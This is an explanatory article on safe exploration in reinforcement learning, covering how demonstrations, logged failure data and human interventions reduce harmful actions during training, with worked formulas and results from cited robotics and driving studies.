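# Human interventions, demonstrations and logged data as sources of safety during reinforcement-learning training

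## Why learning by trial and error causes harm, and what people can supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Nobody tells the agent the correct action for each situation, so it tries different actions, and its learning algorithm makes the ones that led to high scores more frequent. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and learned to control robots. But an agent that learns from the results of its actions will take some actions with bad results, mostly early in training. These mistakes waste computing time in a simulator and can do more harm elsewhere. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, with the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets and, at the start of training,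 may flail at random near workers.

Safe exploration is the problem of learning without causing such damage. People can help by recording how an expert does the task, sharing records of past behaviour (including failures), or watching the agent and stepping in.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $s$, and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r$, a single number. For the robot arm, the state might be the joint angles and a camera image, the action might be a set of motor torques, and the reward might be 1 for each finished widget. The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. The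 agent learns by changing its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability that it picks each action in each state.

The agent aims to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Many algorithms work by estimating a value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. Q-learning, the classic example, adjusts the estimate after each step:

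$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The bracketed term is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the old estimate, and the update changes the estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of that difference.

An agent that always picked the action with the highest estimated value could settle on mediocre behavior and never find anything better. So it has to explore by sometimes taking other actions. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise.

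Algorithms also differ in whose experience they can use. An on-policy method learns only from steps that the current policy has taken, and discards them after the update. An off-policy method can learn from steps taken by another policy, such as an older version of the agent, a different program or a person. It usually keeps these steps in a replay buffer, a large store from which it draws random batches. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), one of the game-playing agents had a buffer that could hold a million steps. The Q-learning update contains no term for who chose the action $a$, so a human's driving or another robot's crash can serve as training data.

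### Why the first violation has to happen

A violation is an event the designers forbid, such as a collision or a dropped part. A catastrophe is a violation that must not happen even once.

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used a small grid world with lava pits that illustrates the difficulty. The goal square gives a reward of +1, a lava pit gives −200, and all other squares give 0. If every estimate starts at zero, an agent next to the lava has the same estimated value for stepping in as for any other move. Only a record of a step that ended in lava can lower that estimate. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the episode ends in the pit, the first fall lowers it from 0 to −20, and the agent's other moves then have higher estimates.

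An agent that stores its value estimates in a plain table must try each dangerous combination of state and action to learn that it is dangerous. A neural network generalises, so one bad outcome also lowers its estimates for similar situations. Saunders and colleagues therefore say that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. They restrict the claim to model-free agents, which learn values or policies directly. A model-based agent, which learns to predict what its actions will do, could in principle foresee some dangers from safe experience, much as chemists can recognise that a compound is toxic before it has poisoned anyone.

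The argument that trial and error causes harm assumes an agent with no prior knowledge, and even a little knowledge can prevent much of that harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) compares buying a tiger with buying a book about tigers as ways to learn about them. A learner needs to know only a little about tigers to see that the book is safer, but an agent whose network starts from random numbers lacks even that knowledge.

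### A worked example: 1,250 violations

Take an agent that spends 5% of its steps beside a hazard and acts at random on 10% of all steps. Beside the hazard, one available action in four is fatal, after which the engineers reset the robot and training resumes. Over a million steps the expected number of violations is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 = 1{,}250.$$

The first violation occurs after about 800 steps on average. The count covers only random actions, not the violations that the agent causes by following its own bad estimates, so improving those estimates does not lower it. An agent with perfect knowledge of the hazard and a 10% random rate would still go over the edge 1,250 times, because random actions don't depend on what it has learned.

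Designers therefore lower the random rate as training goes on. The Space Invaders agent in *Trial without Error* acted entirely at random for its first 25,000 steps. The rate then fell linearly to 1% at step 1,250,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 2,500,000. With that schedule and the same hazard, the random actions in the example cause about 8,200 violations, all but about 160 of them in the first half of the run.

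More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. Some methods treat untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise, which steers the agent towards actions it has no data on. Amodei and colleagues add that a strategy that explores coherently over long stretches could do more harm than random actions, since it can carry out a bad plan to the end.

### Why a limit on average cost does not protect the first million steps

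Designers can penalize an agent for violations, but the right penalty is hard to choose in advance. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designers set the fine too low, reckless driving is profitable. It is easier to specify how many collisions are acceptable and let the algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets the limit.

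The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, the environment returns a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the designers choose a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \le d.$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the prevalent formalism. The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve it, trains the agent on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the measured cost exceeds $d$ and falls when the cost is below $d$.

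None of this protects an agent in its first million steps. The constraint applies only to the policy that the designers want at the end of training, so the agent may violate it while learning. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) recommends the framework as a standard but concedes that it does not by itself provide a way to explore within the limits. The Lagrangian penalty rises only after collisions have happened. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms for constrained problems are safe only once they have converged.

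The limit is also an average. If it is set at 0.01 collisions per episode, an agent that complies can still have about 100 collisions in 10,000 episodes. That may be acceptable when a collision only scratches paint, but preventing a catastrophe requires a stricter constraint that holds at every step, which Kushwaha and colleagues call instantaneous. Their examples include torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Such constraints are hard to learn, and engineers often enforce them with a filter between the agent and the motors.

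Recent theoretical work sets an intermediate requirement, that the policy of every training episode, including the first, must keep its expected cost under $d$. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) accept poor performance during learning but not breaches of safety. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe in an environment that might behave in any way. They assume that at least one policy stays under the limit in every version of the environment that the designers still consider possible. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious starting policy, obtained from recorded data or a simulator. Their agent falls back on this policy whenever the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, reaches the limit.

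### During training or afterwards, in total or per step

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning under safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Training-time safety means few violations while the agent is still learning, whereas test-time safety concerns the finished policy. An agent can achieve either without the other. It can crash a thousand simulated cars during training and still learn to drive carefully. It can also complete training without a crash because a person stopped every bad action, then crash when deployed without supervision.

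The gap shows up in measurements. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid, using a standard on-policy algorithm called PPO, with and without a Lagrangian fine. At the end of training, the fined agents exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as the unfined ones. Over the whole of training, however, their rate of unsafe steps was 24.5% of the unfined agents' rate. Part of that was within the allowance, since the second figure counts every unsafe step and the first only the excess over the limit. Even so, anyone who looked only at the finished policies would have a much rosier picture of what happened along the way. (The fined agents also earned about a quarter of the reward.)

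Researchers also count violations in two ways: as a total, and as a rate, which is the total divided by the number of steps taken. Ray and colleagues prefer the rate because it allows comparison between runs of different lengths, but they admit that a much longer run can "average away" early damage. If the agent in the worked example has its 1,250 violations in the first million steps and none in the next nine million, its rate drops from 1.25 per thousand steps to 0.125, although the number of broken robots stays the same. For a catastrophe, only the total matters and it must be zero, so even a tiny rate can be unsafe. One violation in 10,000 steps amounts to a thousand over ten million steps, which is a modest run in this field.

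### What people can supply, and when it acts

A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task, made before the agent begins training. It can give the agent a sensible starting policy in place of a random one. García and Fernández doubted that demonstrations are enough by themselves, because further exploration leads the agent into states that no demonstration covered, where it has no guidance.

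Logged data, also called offline data, is any record of past behaviour, good or bad, and it can be used both before and during training. Records of bad behaviour are particularly useful because the agent can learn from harm that has already happened. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) observe in *Recovery RL* that an agent needs many violations to learn about constraints by exploring. Before the agent acts, they use recorded violations to train a safety critic, which estimates the chance that an action will lead to a violation later. They keep updating the critic once the agent starts acting.

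In an intervention, an overseer watches the agent and overrides it when it is about to do something dangerous. The overseer can be a person or a program standing in for one, and can block a single action or take over the controls for a while. In the lava world of Abel and colleagues, the overseer stops the fatal step, leaves the agent on its square and sends it a penalty at least as large as the real one. The agent then lowers its estimate of that step's value, just as it would after a fall. Saunders and colleagues tried the same idea on Atari games, where a person blocked actions for some hours before a trained classifier took over. Unlike the other two kinds of help, an intervention requires a person or a reliable program to be present when the agent errs.

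### Early history

García and Fernández trace the idea that a program might learn from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. In 1992 Clouse and Utgoff gave a human teacher an interface for watching a reinforcement learner and supplying an action when it seemed necessary. In 1997 Clouse had the agent request help when its estimates for the available actions were close together. Much of the work that followed involved helicopters, which are expensive and crash easily. Abbeel and Ng derived a flight policy from a teacher's demonstrations in 2005, and the winners of a 2009 helicopter competition seeded their learning algorithm with copies of error-free teachers. In 2008 Hans and colleagues defined a "fatal" transition as one whose reward falls below a set threshold, and had their agent explore only actions it considered safe. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement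 Learning* (2012), García and Fernández started from a mediocre but robust policy and tested their method on tasks including car parking and helicopter hovering. The agent handed control to a teacher when its state was too far from any it had stored. García and Fernández later judged that a fixed distance could trigger the handover too late, so they made the chance of following the teacher rise gradually instead.

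Their 2015 survey sorted this work into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. Human help belongs to the second group. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought safe exploration to a wider audience as one of a handful of research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper says that engineers can often hard-code a rescue, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but predicts that this will fail once an agent's possible accidents become too many to list, as they might for an agent that runs a power grid. Its remedies include demonstrations and human oversight, but it warns that an agent may take too many exploratory actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge.

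## Demonstrations and logged data as a safer starting point

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats the task as ordinary supervised learning. From the recorded states $s$ and the expert's actions $a$, a program fits a policy, usually a neural network, that predicts the action from the state:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[\ell(\pi(s),a)\bigr]$$

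Here $D$ is the set of recorded pairs, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the expert's action. Cloning needs no reward. The learner takes no action until the fitting is over, so it cannot break anything during training.

A controller that accurately predicts the recorded actions can still behave badly when it acts on its own. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller to imitate a person's laps in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where the kart can fall off at any point. More laps of human driving did not reduce the controller's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. Another controller learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that always jumped well before it reached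 an obstacle. This controller often got stuck when it ended up right against an obstacle, because it had no example of what to do there.

Both clones suffered from distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent later encounters. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few of the states that follow one, and the clones perform worst in those states.

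### Compounding error and DAgger

Suppose that a clone picks the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and that no step can cost more than 1. If mistakes had no lasting effect, an episode of $T$ steps would contain about $\varepsilon T$ of them. But a single mistake can take the clone somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at step $t$ can therefore cost up to $T-t+1$. Adding up these costs, each with probability $\varepsilon$, gives about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. In an earlier paper, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this form, where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy:

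$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound on extra cost is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no lasting effect. Doubling the episode length quadruples the bound. This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a prediction task in which each output is an input for the next. Their formula for this task gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps at the same error rate.

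Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's advice on the states that the learner itself reaches. It works in rounds:

1. The expert does the task, and a program trains a first clone on the recordings.
2. The clone does the task. The expert labels each state it visits with the action that the expert would have taken.
3. The program adds the labelled states to the dataset and trains a new clone on everything collected so far.
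4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the designers keep the clone that performs best on validation data.

After enough rounds, at least one of the clones satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ now refers to states that the learners visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With $u=1$ and the same numbers as before, the middle term is 0.1 instead of 10. The last term does not grow with $T$.

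The improvement depends on $u$. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small. But if one wrong action sends a car over a cliff, even the expert cannot undo it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the middle term is back at 10. DAgger's guarantee is therefore no better than cloning's for irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

DAgger also adds a risk that cloning does not have, because the learner must visit dangerous states before the expert can label them. The expert's label records what the learner should have done, but the system still carries out the learner's own action. In the kart game, DAgger's clone almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15, but earlier, worse clones had to drive the training laps. The game put the kart back on the track after each fall, which would not happen with a real car.

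An optional feature reduces this exposure by replacing the learner's action with the expert's at random. The probability of replacement at each step of round $i$ is $\beta_i$, which falls from round to round. Because the replacement is random, it is no more likely at the edge of the track than in the middle. Later variants let the expert decide when to take over.

### Offline reinforcement learning

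Cloning copies the demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a fixed dataset, but it uses the recorded rewards to estimate which actions were worth taking. In principle, it can combine the best parts of many mediocre episodes.

The Q-learning update can use steps from any source, but it takes a maximum over next actions, including actions that nobody in the dataset ever took. Suppose a log of careful driving shows cars braking before a bend, which is worth 10, and never accelerating into it. The network has no data on accelerating there and might estimate its value at 12. The update then uses 12 as the value of reaching the bend and raises its estimates for the actions that lead there. An agent on the road would soon try accelerating, crash and lower the estimate, but an offline agent can't make that correction. The errors also don't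 average out, because the maximum systematically selects estimates that are too high.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, counters this by lowering the values of the actions that the agent would choose and raising those of the recorded actions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, use a version that minimises

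$$\beta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(y-Q(s,a))^2\bigr].$$

The last term is the usual Q-learning error, where $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The weight $\beta$ sets how conservative the estimates are. If the agent's choices match the recorded ones, the first two terms cancel, so the penalty applies only where the agent departs from the data. In the example, the penalty would push the value of accelerating below that of braking if $\beta$ were large enough.

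Other methods restrict the policy rather than the value estimates. TD3+BC, which *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) uses for pretraining, trains the policy to maximize an action's estimated value minus its squared distance from the recorded action.

### Learning from data with cost labels

None of these methods can distinguish a violation from a low reward. Offline safe learning adds a cost label to each recorded step. It then uses only these records to solve a constrained Markov decision process with cost limit $\kappa$, and usually keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data.

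Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce safe offline learning to a series of ordinary offline problems. They replace each recorded reward with $r - \lambda\,(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa)$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight and $(1-\gamma)\kappa$ is each step's share of the allowance. They then train an offline agent briefly, adjust $\lambda$ and repeat. In practice, they choose $\lambda$ from a few fixed values, and even two values gave good results on a standard benchmark.

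A second approach sorts whole episodes into two sets. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) put the safe episodes with the highest returns into a desirable set, and all the unsafe episodes, along with the safe ones with the lowest returns, into an undesirable set. They then train the policy to make desirable episodes likely and undesirable ones unlikely. On most of 38 simulated control tasks, the trained policies earned high rewards within the cost limit. They developed this method because earlier ones, which turn the overall limit into a constraint on each step, were often either too cautious to be useful or unsafe.

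Most of this research limits the average cost, although *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines safety for each state. Chemingui and colleagues report that most earlier methods could not handle tight limits on average cost (small values of $\kappa$), although many safety-critical applications need them.

Offline training causes no new violations because the policy never acts during training, though any violations in the dataset did happen when the data was collected. It also leaves the policy untested. Its designers could estimate its cost from the same dataset, but Chemingui and colleagues describe such estimates as highly unstable and prone to error. The policy can therefore exceed its cost limit when it first acts. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues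 (2024) trained offline policies for six simulated tasks with a limit of 20 units of cost per episode. Before any fine-tuning, four stayed below the limit and the other two reached 39 and 72.

### Recorded driving alone, in two studies

Two studies in the driving simulator MetaDrive measured how well a policy drives when it learns from recorded data without further practice. The car has to reach a destination on roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles, and the researchers count its collisions. They test the finished policies on road layouts not used in training. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) recorded one hour of human driving for *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. Peng and colleagues instead recorded the driving of a neural network that they had trained with reinforcement learning and a collision penalty.

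| | Li, Peng and Zhou | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | a person | a trained network |
| Recorded steps | about 36,000 | 250,000 |
| Training scenes | 50 | 100 |
| Demonstrator: success, collisions per episode | 98%, 0.16 | 86%, 1.26 |
| Cloning: success, collisions per episode | 1%, 1.00 | 57%, 0.13 |
| Conservative Q-learning: success, collisions per episode | 11%, 6.82 | 72%, 0.24 |

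The policy cloned from an hour of nearly faultless human driving almost never reached its destination. Conservative Q-learning arrived slightly more often but had almost seven collisions per episode. In the other study, both methods collided less often than the network they had learned from. The cloned policy in that study had few collisions partly because it drove slowly, averaging 15 km/h compared with 27.5 km/h for the study's best agent.

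The table does not show that a machine makes a better teacher than a person, because the second study had about seven times as much data and twice as many training scenes, and either difference could account for much of the gap. The first study's reward also included a bonus for speed, which affects Q-learning but not cloning. A network's driving may be easier for another network to copy than a person's, but neither study compared demonstrators using the same amount of data. Cloning also failed on human driving in a small trial by Peng and colleagues, but that trial used even less data (15,000 steps on a single map).

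Both teams also tried methods that use demonstrations while the learner drives. Peng and colleagues' DAgger agent succeeded in 66% of test episodes, against 57% for plain cloning, with 0.67 collisions per episode. Li, Peng and Zhou tested GAIL, which rewards a learner for driving in a way that a classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. It reached 13% success and had about 3,700 collisions during training, more than the roughly 2,800 of a standard reinforcement-learning agent with a collision penalty. Demonstrations alone do not make training safe if the learner has to practise. (Both teams got much better results when the demonstrator could take over the wheel during practice.)

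### How fine-tuning can undo a safe start

Recorded data is rarely enough, so engineers often pretrain an agent offline and then let it improve by acting, which researchers call offline-to-online learning. They hope the agent will skip the dangerous early phase, but within a few updates it may forget what it learned offline.

One cause is removing the constraints that kept the agent close to the data. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* drops the TD3+BC penalty when the robot starts to act, because the penalty may prevent it from adapting. Without the penalty, the agent can choose actions that are not in the dataset, and its value estimates for those actions are guesses. But an agent trained with the penalty may never improve much on the demonstrations.

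The cost estimates can make the agent too cautious or too reckless. Most recorded steps in safety datasets have a cost of zero, so the network learns to predict almost no cost for anything familiar. Offline safe methods also deliberately overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions. An agent with these estimates has no incentive to leave the familiar region, even when a better and equally safe policy lies just outside it. But if the estimate for a dangerous action is too low, the agent will try it.

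Chen and colleagues observed both outcomes in BallCircle, a simulated task in which a ball earns reward by moving in a circle inside a boundary. One offline method produced a policy with a return of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates of ordinary fine-tuning, its cost had fallen to zero and its return to 55. A policy from a different offline method started with a return of 394 and a cost of 19, just under the limit of 20. After the same number of updates, its cost had risen to 102 and its return had fallen to 175.

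They also found that the penalty weight $\lambda$ does not carry over from offline to online training. In BallCircle, one offline method ended with a weight of about 1,500, whereas online training needed about 0.65. Starting online training at 1,500 would make the penalty for any cost outweigh the reward, while starting at zero lets costs climb until the weight has risen enough to limit them.

### Marvel and later repairs

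Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, addresses each problem. Before the agent acts, Marvel holds the offline policy fixed and re-estimates its reward and cost values from the same dataset, without the offline penalties. An extra term raises both values where the policy's choice of action is uncertain, which encourages some exploration later.

To check the result, they ranked actions by estimated value and compared the ranking with measured returns. On recorded BallCircle states, the correlation rose from −0.39 to 0.83 for reward and from 0.17 to 0.83 for cost. The negative value means that the original reward estimates tended to rank worse actions higher. From random starting points, which may lie outside the data, the correlation for cost reached only 0.36. The cost estimates are therefore least reliable where a new agent is most likely to behave unsafely.

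During fine-tuning, Marvel sets the penalty weight with a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering. The weight is the sum of three terms, which depend on how far the cost exceeds the limit, how much excess has built up, and how fast the cost is rising. Marvel also makes the controller react more strongly when the recent average cost is above the limit and more gently when it is below. This lets the weight adjust within a few updates, whatever its starting value.

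After 100 updates in BallCircle, Marvel had a return of 580 and a cost of 19.2, while an agent that learned from scratch had a return of 171 and a cost of 89. By the end of training, Marvel's cost was within the limit in all six main tasks, ranging from 0.9 to 20.0.

Violations still occur because the limit permits them. Marvel's cost ended within two units of the limit in four of the six tasks, as expected of an agent that maximises reward up to a limit. Each update uses three episodes, so the 500 updates in BallCircle take 1,500 episodes. At 19 units per episode, the total cost would be about 28,500 units. Chen and colleagues also note that costs can spike at the start of fine-tuning, before the controller brings them down.

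A more recent approach leaves part of the pretrained system unchanged. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) pretrains a robot arm's task policy on demonstrations and then improves it online. A separate model, trained partly on recorded failures, predicts failures a few steps ahead, and a recovery policy steers away from them. Both stay frozen during fine-tuning, so the agent's changing estimates cannot corrupt them. When the model predicts too much risk, the recovery policy's action replaces the agent's. Wendl and colleagues' approach also relies on a component that online learning cannot make worse, the cautious starting policy it falls back on.

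Li, Lei and colleagues count episodes with a failure that a person would have to fix, such as pushing an object out of reach or into a fragile vase. Over a million fine-tuning steps, their agents had between about 880 and 3,390 such episodes, depending on the simulated task. On average, this was 43.6% fewer than for agents with the same pretraining but no protection. On a real Franka arm, in 50 training episodes per task, failures fell by 73.1%. Recording all the demonstrations took a person only 30 to 60 minutes of remote control per task.

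The same study supports the finding that standard safe methods work poorly when fine-tuning a pretrained policy. On a task of pushing a puck within a boundary, three of these methods achieved returns between 95 and 421 from the same starting policy, compared with 4,594 for the new method. Li, Lei and colleagues suspect that the standard methods' objectives move the policy away from what it learned in pretraining.

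### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

An off-policy agent can learn from demonstrations while it acts, instead of pretraining on them. In RLPD, which Philip Ball and colleagues published in 2023, half of each training batch comes from recorded data and half from the agent's own experience. This is useful when rewards are rare. A robot rewarded only for fully inserting a plug may go hours without a reward, but the demonstrations supply successful steps in every batch. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues built on RLPD in SERL, a software package for real robots.

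The data in the replay buffer changes what the agent learns but does not restrict its actions. RLPD starts with an untrained policy, so its first actions are no safer than those of any other untrained agent. It reduces violations mainly by shortening training. When Chen and colleagues simply added offline data to the replay buffer of a safe reinforcement-learning agent, its safety cost rose well above the limit.

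Training can still be slow with many demonstrations in the buffer. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested SERL with 20 demonstrations for each of several delicate manipulation tasks. After eight minutes of training, SERL inserted a USB plug in 20 of 50 attempts but failed all 50 with a larger plug. It also failed every attempt to hang up a coat hanger after 33 minutes of training.

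### Demonstrations as a place to return to

Demonstrations also show which states are safe. If an expert passed through a state and went on to finish the task, there is a safe way forward from that state. Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues, who later developed Recovery RL, used this to restrict exploration in SAVED.

SAVED learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. It also estimates how densely the states from successful episodes cover each region, and treats the dense regions as a safe set. At every step, the planner considers many short action sequences and discards those that are likely to violate a constraint or end outside the safe set. The robot takes the first action of the best remaining sequence, then plans again. It can briefly leave the safe set to try something new, as long as the model predicts a way back.

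Each new success adds its states to the set, so the robot can gradually explore further from the original demonstrations. A successor, LS3, does the same for robots that rely on camera images by defining the set in a compressed representation of those images. The protection depends on the accuracy of the learned model. If the model mispredicts where a plan will end, the robot can end up outside the set with no known way back.

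Liu and colleagues use a simpler version of the idea that requires no model. A person records a single demonstration at a safe distance from obstacles, and their system, AutoSERL, uses it as a reference path. When the robot's hand strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the path, a motion planner moves it back to within 5 mm. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a marked recovery point and replays part of the demonstration. With the same training time as SERL, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on the plug, USB and hanger tasks.

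The comparison measured successes, so it does not show how many collisions the path prevented. The path is safe only while the obstacles stay where they were when the person recorded it. In the experiments with fixed starting positions, AutoSERL switches off all its interventions as soon as the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of them, and the robot then explores without protection.

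## Learning from recorded failures where danger lies

Successful demonstrations show where an agent can go, but little about what would happen elsewhere. If every recorded driver stays a metre from the edge of the road, a program that learns from the recordings has no data on whether driving closer is dangerous. SAVED and AutoSERL deal with this by keeping the robot near the states in successful recordings, which also rules out many places that are safe but unfamiliar. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) instead adds recorded failures to the data. The failures affect only the estimates of how good each situation is, while the policy learns from successes alone. This significantly reduced collisions in simulation and on real robots.

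The agent can cause these failures by accident during training, or people can arrange them beforehand and choose when and at what speed they happen. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) suggests collecting the experience in a simulator, on a slow-moving robot or with a person present, or taking it from existing records of car accidents.

To record failures for Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues wrote simple programs that caused them deliberately. In the navigation tasks, a program placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper has to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, a program guided the gripper to the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. The recordings don't have to show anyone completing the task, so they can come from other work in the same environment.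 But they should cover many kinds of failure, because the agent learns little about any that are missing.

### How a safety critic estimates risk

The recorded failures train the safety critic, the network that estimates the risk of a later violation. Each recorded step has a label $c$, which is 1 if the step is a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic's estimate should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\bigr],$$

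where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the current policy takes there. Training moves the network's output towards the right-hand side, much as in Q-learning, with violations in place of rewards. The factor $(1-c)$ is there because an episode ends at its first violation, so nothing after that counts.

Repeated updates carry the information backwards through the recordings. A violation gets the value 1. If it was certain to happen, the step before it gets $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.8$, these earlier values are 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, so a system that intervenes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.3 does so up to five steps before the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues used this $\gamma$ and threshold in their simplest navigation task. In a maze they chose $\gamma = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.15, which gives only two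 steps of warning.

The value compared with the threshold depends on how soon a collision would happen as well as how likely it is, so the threshold is not a probability. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a 40% chance of a collision on the next step has a value of 0.32 and triggers an intervention at a threshold of 0.3, but a certain collision ten steps away has a value of 0.11 and does not. A certain collision triggers an intervention only in the last five steps. This is harmless if the agent can still avoid the collision then, but a fast car may lose the ability to do so much earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a state a dead end if every possible course of action from it leads to a violation. It shows that if a violation always follows within $H$ steps of entering a dead end, a threshold of $\gamma^H$ keeps the agent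 out. The proof assumes an environment without randomness and a critic that is exactly right. For a car that needs ten steps to stop, the threshold would have to be about 0.11 instead of 0.3.

A higher $\gamma$ also gives earlier warning. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics' estimates, they found that too high a $\gamma$ spread the risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart.

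### What to do when the estimate is too high

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, uses the critic to filter actions. The policy proposes several actions, and the system discards those whose predicted risk is above the threshold. It then picks one of the rest, weighted by its probability under the policy, or takes the lowest-risk action if none passes. The critic is trained on an easier task where failures are tolerable, then keeps filtering actions while the agent learns a harder one. For example, a simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and an agent with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often.

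The threshold lets the designers choose how much risk to accept. In another task, a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, while a longer path avoids the lava. At a threshold of 0.05 the agent took the longer path, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy instead. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent acts, the system trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on the recorded failures.
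2. At every step, the task policy, which is trained only to maximise reward, proposes an action.
3. If the estimated risk of that action is at or below the threshold, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.
4. The system stores what happened and updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. One is a network trained to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other learns a model of how the environment responds, uses it to simulate many short action sequences, and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total risk.

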